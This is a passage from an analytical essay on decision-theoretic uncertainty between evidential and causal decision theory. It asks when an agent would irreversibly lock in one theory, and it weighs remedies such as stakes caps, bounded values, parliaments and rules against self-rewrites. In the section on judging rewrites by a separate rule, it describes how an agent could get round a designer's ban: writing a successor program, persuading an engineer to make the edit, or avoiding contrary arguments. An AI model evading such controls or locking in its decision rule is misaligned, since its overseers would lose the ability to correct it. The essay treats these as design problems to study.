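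A problem arises if choosing a rule is *better* evidence about the others than the agent's later acts will be. Once she has settled on a rule and can predict how she will act under it, those acts may tell her nothing new about anyone else. Suppose she has a 1% credence in EDT and there are 10,000 others with a one-point correlation. When she chooses her rule, EDT's stakes are about 889 lives and its weighted stakes are 8.89, against 0.99 for CDT. If the correlation has disappeared by the time she faces the boxes, EDT's stakes will have fallen to 8.8 and its weighted stakes to 0.088, so she will take both boxes under the MEV rule. If she had locked in EDT, she would still take one. When she chooses her rule, she therefore calculates that locking in EDT is about 7.9 lives better than keeping the MEV rule.

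This is an exception to the result in favour of keeping the rule, because the stakes no longer stay the same. She could remedy this by adopting EDT, but she could also adopt a rule that weighs the two theories in each problem using the stakes as they looked when she chose the rule. On the day of the rewrite, she would expect this rule to do at least as well as EDT, and better in any problem where CDT's weighted stakes were larger. The exception also matters less for an agent who can't foresee what she will do, since she will still learn something about agents like her from her later acts.

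An infinite universe, where EDT's stakes can grow without limit, strengthens the case for locking in EDT against a later self who might stop hedging. If the agent's credence in EDT is 10% and the chance of wrongly concluding in favour of CDT is only one in a billion, lock-in is worthwhile in any region that contains more than about 920 million exact copies of her. There is always a larger region, so any chance of error above zero is enough to make lock-in worthwhile in a large enough region.

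But if she will keep hedging, lock-in again gains her almost nothing, because she would follow EDT given any positive credence in it. Locking in EDT might not secure the result she wants either, because EDT would no longer favour taking one box if she later gave up Expected Catching Up and treated all infinite totals as equal. To prevent this, she would also have to lock in a view about infinite value.

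### Does her credence stop mattering?

For any finite stakes, an uncertain agent should lock in the higher-stakes theory only if her credence in it is high enough. If she must choose a single theory, the minimum credence is the usual threshold, with the stakes added up over all the problems she expects to face.

If she distrusts her later conclusions, the threshold for locking in EDT is

p > 1/(1 + r × e/d)

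This is higher than the threshold for *acting* on EDT, which is 1/(1 + r), as long as she is more likely to conclude in favour of CDT when it is correct than when it isn't. The table uses the earlier stakes ratio of 880 and a 90% chance of rightly concluding in favour of CDT. At this ratio, the threshold for acting on EDT is about 0.11%.

| Chance of wrongly concluding in favour of CDT | Credence in EDT needed to lock it in |
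|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 9.3% |
| 0.1% | 51% |
| None | Lock-in never pays |

With a 1% credence in EDT, she should take one box today, but she should not lock in EDT in any row of this table. If she expects her later thinking to be wrong only one time in a thousand, she should lock in EDT only if she already thinks EDT is more likely than CDT.

If there is some chance that the agent would mistakenly abandon EDT and stop hedging, then for any credence in EDT above zero, some finite stakes are high enough to make locking in EDT worthwhile. In an infinite universe, the stakes may always be that high. Even then, an agent with a credence of exactly zero would have no reason to lock in EDT.

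The agent's credence in each decision theory stops mattering completely only after lock-in. Even then, the agent can change its mind about everything except its decision theory. For instance, if it discovered that evil twins outnumber good ones, it might switch from taking one box to taking both, because EDT would then recommend two-boxing.

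## What could prevent lock-in, and at what cost?

Locking in EDT looked attractive when its stakes were enormous and the agent expected a mistaken argument to persuade her to stop hedging. A designer could try to prevent lock-in by making enormous stakes count for less, or by limiting how the agent may change her own decision rule. Most published proposals concern moral uncertainty or commitment in general. Their proponents have not applied them to EDT and CDT, as the calculations below do.

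### Capping the stakes ratio

If the agent never lets one theory's stakes count for more than ten times the other's, the threshold credence in EDT, 1/(1 + r), can't fall below 1/11, or about 9.1%. With less credence in EDT than that, she follows CDT whenever the two disagree, however many lives are at stake according to EDT. The abstract of the Wager hints at a restriction like this when it claims that hedging is appropriate if the credences "aren't very different". But MacAskill and colleagues give no figure, and their own example uses a 1% credence in EDT.

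In a choice between two acts, the cap in practice makes the agent ignore any theory with a credence below 9.1%, and it has almost no other effect. In High-Stakes Predictor I, an agent with a 9% credence in EDT would therefore take the stick of gum and give up what she regards as a 9% chance of saving a million children. With a 20% credence in EDT, she would follow EDT whenever its stakes are more than four times CDT's, so cutting a ratio of 1,000 down to 10 would not change her choice.

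The cap also fails when one theory is indifferent. In Empty Box, CDT's stakes are zero, so a cap of ten times those stakes is also zero, and the agent has no reason to take one box even if she is 90% confident in EDT. A designer could add an exception for ties. But if the empty box held one dollar instead, an agent with a 5% credence in EDT would take both boxes, although EDT's stakes are about $980,000.

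A further test is whether the agent reaches the same verdicts when she makes decisions separately as when she chooses one policy for all of them. Suppose she has a 20% credence in EDT and expects two unrelated problems. The stakes in the first are $50 for EDT and $10 for CDT, and in the second they are $1,000 and $1. If she decides separately, she follows EDT in both, because the ratios of EDT's stakes to CDT's are 5 and (after the cap) 10, and her credences require only a ratio above 4. If she chooses one policy for both, EDT's stakes total $1,050 and CDT's total $11, so the cap reduces EDT's total to $110 and its $50 in the first problem to about $5.24. Weighted by her credences, the stakes in the first problem are then $1.05 for EDT and $8 for CDT, so she follows CDT there.

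So the second problem has changed her answer to the first, although the two are unrelated. This never happens when she maximizes MEV without a cap. She could avoid it by comparing policies in pairs and capping each comparison separately, since two policies that differ only in the first problem have a stakes ratio of 5.

The same difficulty affects lock-in, because adopting a rule is choosing a policy. The agent in the earlier example faced stakes of 880 lives and one life, with a 5% chance of wrongly settling on CDT and a 90% chance of rightly doing so. According to EDT, locking in EDT saves 44 lives on average (5% of 880), and according to CDT it loses 0.9 (90% of one). If the cap applies to these two averages, she should lock in EDT whenever her credence in it is above 9.1%, so an agent with a 10% credence still would. If the cap applies to each later problem first, she needs a credence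 of about 64%. A designer who wanted the cap to prevent lock-in would therefore have to apply it to each later problem first.

### Giving each theory equal influence

A more drastic change is to rescale the theories so that neither can have more at stake. Baker discusses a method that aims to give equally credible theories equal influence. It rescales each theory's values so that both sets have the same variance, a standard measure of how spread out numbers are.

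With only two options, each option's value lies half the stakes away from the average, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is half the stakes. Dividing by it gives every theory stakes of 2. The agent then compares 2p with 2(1 − p), so she follows the theory she finds more credible, whatever the original stakes were. She would take the gum in High-Stakes Predictor I with a 40% credence in EDT, and leave the visible wish behind in High-Stakes Predictor II with a 60% credence.

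Baker illustrates the problem with equal influence using a person evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a religion that is based on the film *The Big Lebowski* and advises people to take it easy. It seems that she should give much more of her time and money to the poor than to bowling, but equal influence would give both the same weight.

The rescaling also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the agent in High-Stakes Predictor I has a third option, which is to leave both boxes and kill a million children. This option is terrible according to both theories, but adding it greatly increases the spread of CDT's values, so the value of a stick of gum becomes tiny by comparison. EDT's rescaled stakes between the two original acts are now about 1.2, while CDT's are almost zero. As a result, an agent with a 10% credence in EDT switches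 from taking both boxes to taking one.

A designer could equalize the two theories' variance across all the decisions the agent expects to face, instead of within each one. In the earlier set of ten problems, an agent with a 10% credence in EDT would then follow EDT in the large problem and CDT in the nine small ones, just as she would under MEV. But an altruist may expect EDT's stakes to be hundreds of times higher in *every* problem. Rescaling would then shrink those stakes by the same factor in each problem, and she would always follow the theory she finds more credible.

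### Bounding the values

Another possibility is to let higher stakes count for more, but only up to a limit. Baker considers passing each theory's values through a function such as

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

and then maximizing the expected value of U. The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out at 1, so U(10) is 9.97 and U(1,000,000) is 100. In Baker's example, a moderate moral theory values one act at 10 and another at 5, while a fanatical theory values them at 5 and 1,000,000. Someone with a credence of only 0.00001 in the fanatical theory should choose the second act if she maximizes expected value, by about 15 to 10. With the bound, she should choose the first, by about 10 to 5.

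Applying this bound to lives preserves the High-Stakes Predictor verdicts for nearly everyone, since a million lives still count for far more than a stick of gum. The table compares the bound with the other rules, assuming, as before, that a life is worth a million sticks of gum. It measures each act's value relative to the worse act. The last two columns are for the agent whose stakes are 880 lives and one life.

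| Rule | Credence in EDT needed to take one box in High-Stakes Predictor I | Credence needed to lock in EDT, applying the rule to the rewrite itself | Credence needed to lock in EDT, applying the rule to each later problem first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEV | One in a trillion | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Bound of 100 lives | One in a hundred million | 2.1% | 15% |
| Cap of 10 on the stakes ratio | 9.1% | 9.1% | 64% |
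| Equal variance | 50% | 50% | 95% |

The bound has the most effect in an infinite universe. EDT's stakes count for at most 100 lives however many copies of the agent there are, so a one-in-a-billion credence in EDT is no longer enough to outweigh CDT when CDT's stakes are one life.

But once both theories' stakes are near the limit, she treats them as about equal. Baker imagines someone with a 49% credence in a theory whose stakes are 100,000 and a 51% credence in one whose stakes are 10,000. Both numbers become 100, so she follows the second theory, although the stakes are ten times higher on the first. A higher limit would fix this example, but the same problem would arise with larger stakes.

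Where she puts zero also starts to matter. Under MEV, adding the same amount to the value of every act changes nothing. But if she includes 50,000 lives that distant agents will save whatever she does, U is so flat at that point that one more life makes practically no difference to it, and CDT's stakes disappear. Measuring from the worse act, as in the table, avoids this, but the designer has to choose and justify that convention.

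Baker argues that some credible moral theories plainly have unbounded values, so we can't avoid these difficulties by claiming that every sensible theory is bounded. Baker quotes Bradley Monton's point that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit, each of whom matters as much as the others. EDT and CDT are easier to bound, because both use the agent's own values and are bounded if those values are. But an altruist with bounded values would have to accept that saving a child matters less when many others have already been saved.

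### Fanaticism at the next level

An agent who takes uncertainty about decision theories seriously should presumably also be uncertain whether to bound her values. Baker points out that the unbounded rule, MEV, will always have more at stake, so reasoning like the Wager's would count against the bounded rule. Suppose she has a 0.1% credence in EDT, and a million lives are at stake according to EDT but only one according to CDT. The bounded rule favours CDT's act by about 0.9, and MEV favours EDT's by about 999. Even if she is 99% confident in the bounded rule, EDT's act wins by about 10 to 0.9 when she weighs the two rules by their stakes.

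We could also try excluding theories that we *know* to be false, even if our credence in them isn't quite zero. Baker considers this and argues that we don't know enough to exclude every high-stakes moral theory. We don't seem to know enough to exclude EDT either, since a fifth of the specialists in a survey side with its answer to Newcomb's problem.

Baker concludes that maximizing expected choiceworthiness looks much less plausible than its non-fanatical rivals, though he allows that a fanatical theory could still be true. He mentions the possible reply that people should hedge between moral theories but follow the correct decision theory, whether or not they know what it is. This would protect moral hedging from the objection about higher-level doubts, but it would require giving up hedging between EDT and CDT.

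An agent who already maximizes MEV would not adopt a cap, a bound or equal variance, because she calculates that MEV does at least as well as any of them if her later judgement is sound. So the designer would have to build the change in from the start.

### A parliament of theories

In the parliamentary model, the agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates debate and bargain over what she should do. Baker lists this among the approaches that avoid fanaticism.

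Suppose the agent has a 10% credence in EDT and faces the ten problems. EDT's stakes are $1,000 in the large problem and $1 in each small one, while CDT's are $1 in the large problem and $10 in each small one. Suppose also that without a deal, the delegates settle each problem by a lottery that the evidentialists have a 10% chance of winning. They could instead agree to let the evidentialists decide the large problem and the causalists decide the nine small ones.

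| | Value to the evidentialists, by EDT's standards | Value to the causalists, by CDT's standards |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery for each problem | $100.90 | $81.90 |
| One lottery to lock in a theory for all ten | $100.90 | $81.90 |
| The deal | $1,000 | $90 |

Both sides prefer the deal to any lottery, including one that would lock in a theory. The agent does what MEV recommends without anyone having to compare the value of a dollar under EDT with its value under CDT.

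MacAskill thinks a parliament is unnecessary here because EDT and CDT are easy to compare, so the agent can take an expectation directly. This seems right if the parliament is meant to avoid the need for a common scale, but less convincing if it is meant to limit the influence of improbable theories, because that influence is a problem even when the scale is clear.

The parliament works less well when its members have nothing to trade. If High-Stakes Predictor I were the only decision the agent would ever face, the causalists would have no reason to compromise, and she would have a 90% chance of taking the gum. Her credences may also change before a deal is complete. The evidentialists might concede the small problems first, and her credence in EDT might then drop to 1% before the large problem arrives. They would want the deal to bind her anyway, but an agent who keeps old deals regardless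 of what she has learned since is partly locked in.

### Postponing irreversible rewrites

A designer could instead leave the weighted sum alone and forbid the agent from irreversibly rewriting herself until she has thought longer. *Clarifying ‘wisdom’* (DiGiovanni, 2025) discusses a policy of this kind, under which AI systems would have to become wiser before doing anything irreversible in very unfamiliar domains.

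Waiting can be expensive if a predictor will examine the agent tomorrow, since both EDT and CDT would have her become a one-boxer today. But she could get the million without locking in a decision theory, by binding herself to take one box from this predictor on Friday. The commitment would lapse on Saturday, and she would remain free to change her mind about everything else. A ban on lock-in that still allowed commitments to particular acts would therefore cost her much less, though she would still miss out on money from predictors she hadn't foreseen.

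Waiting also has a disadvantage under competition, because an agent that has to wait before committing itself would lose the race to one that doesn't. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, so the first to throw out his steering wheel wins. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that such races could push early AI systems to commit themselves before they have thought carefully.

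The agent may also disagree with the ban. In the example with 880 lives at stake, she valued an immediate lock-in at 3.59 lives, so she would look for a way around the ban.

### Judging rewrites by a separate rule

The agent could use MEV for ordinary decisions and a stricter rule for changes to her own code. That rule might require 90% credence in a theory before she could lock it in, however high the stakes.

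However, it is hard to say which decisions are about an agent's own code. If the strict rule stops an agent with a 10% credence in EDT from making the edit, she could instead write a new program that always follows EDT and put it in charge of her work. Since writing programs is an ordinary act, she would judge it by MEV, and it would be worth the same 3.59 lives, minus the effort of writing it. She could also persuade an engineer to make the edit for her, or refuse to read anything in favour of CDT.

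To close these gaps, the strict rule would have to cover any act that fixes how later decisions get made, including a philanthropist choosing who will run her foundation and perhaps someone publishing a persuasive essay. Whatever applies the rule would also have to foresee the consequences of ordinary acts at least as well as the part of the agent that chooses them. Otherwise it would approve a successor without realizing what the successor would do.

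### Revising old commitments

Macé and colleagues propose that an agent keep its commitments but reinterpret them as it comes to understand more. They consider an agent that follows updateless decision theory but did not think of every relevant possibility when it made its plan. When a new possibility occurs to it, a *closed-minded* agent sticks to the plan, while an *open-minded* agent works out what probability it should have given that possibility in the first place, and then follows the plan that would have been best.

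Their example is a game of Chicken against a predictor who moves first. Alice plans to dare (drive straight) whatever he does, because a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve. But he dares, and it occurs to her only then that some predictors may be crazy and dare no matter what. If she decides she should have thought normal and crazy predictors equally likely, her plans compare as follows.

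| Alice's plan | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An open-minded Alice swerves and avoids the crash that closed-mindedness would cause. But a normal predictor can exploit her by deliberately daring, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues describe a second version of open-mindedness that prevents this, in which she returns to her old plan whenever revising it would make her exploitable. They prefer the first version, because the second can require her to follow a plan she now thinks was a mistake from the beginning. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) also defends open-mindedness and applies it to AI alignment.

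Open-mindedness doesn't rule out lock-in. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded only if staying open-minded took more computation, might lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse, or made others treat it differently. The first two reasons closely resemble those an uncertain agent had for locking in EDT.

Their proposal also covers a different kind of discovery from the one that matters here. Alice learns about a new type of predictor, whereas an agent unsure about EDT and CDT may learn that it has been using the wrong standard for judging plans. DiGiovanni suggests extending open-mindedness to any refinement that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse, but this requires a definition of "maximally wise".

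In his example of how this could go wrong, an AI system commits itself to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted. It defines that version as having the system's current hypotheses, principles for setting prior probabilities and view of what exists. Later it stops fully accepting Bayesian epistemology, the view that beliefs should be probabilities revised in a particular way as evidence arrives, and no longer thinks in terms of priors. The commitment still refers to priors, so the system has accidentally locked itself into Bayesianism.

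An agent that keeps the MEV rule to stay open about EDT and CDT runs a similar risk. It can change its credence in either theory, but it will go on multiplying values by credences even if it comes to think this is the wrong way to handle uncertainty.

### The attitudes an AI system starts with

DiGiovanni argues that we can't leave all of the work on decision theory to an AI system, even one that is good at philosophy. He includes decision theory and normative uncertainty among what he calls "wisdom concepts". These concepts help to define what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but we have no objective way to check whether a view about them is correct. For example, we can't test whether a system gives EDT the right credence in the way that we can test its weather forecasts. The first systems to which people hand these questions will start with some attitude towards them, which will shape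 what their successors decide. Even a very capable system with no wish to harm anyone could start with attitudes that we would reject after careful thought.

We have a little evidence about how present systems reason in such cases. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and its explanations tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, as CDT would. Others treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, which is closer to EDT. The experimenters collected only ten answers for each setting, and three of the models also cooperated when told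 that a score existed but was unavailable, so they may have been responding partly to the mention of similarity. Kundu and colleagues also cite evaluations by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. None of this shows what a model would do if it could rewrite its own decision rule, because its move in a game doesn't reveal whether it is at all uncertain about EDT and CDT, whether it would weigh them by their stakes, or whether it would want its successors to reason as it does.

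Some proposals would give AI systems more power only if the systems are open to changing their values. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, but only systems that will change their values in response to new evidence. The systems should also have no interest in locking in their current values, unless they have strong reason to think those values are correct. If there are no moral facts, he would have the systems act on a compromise between the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection, reached through a parliament that represents each theory according to its support.

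These conditions concern values, but a designer could extend them to decision theory. The exception for values that are probably correct would then not cover an agent that locks in EDT because the stakes are higher under EDT, since that agent may think EDT is probably false. The extended conditions would be harder to enforce, because a system could pass every test of its willingness to revise its values and still have a fixed decision theory.
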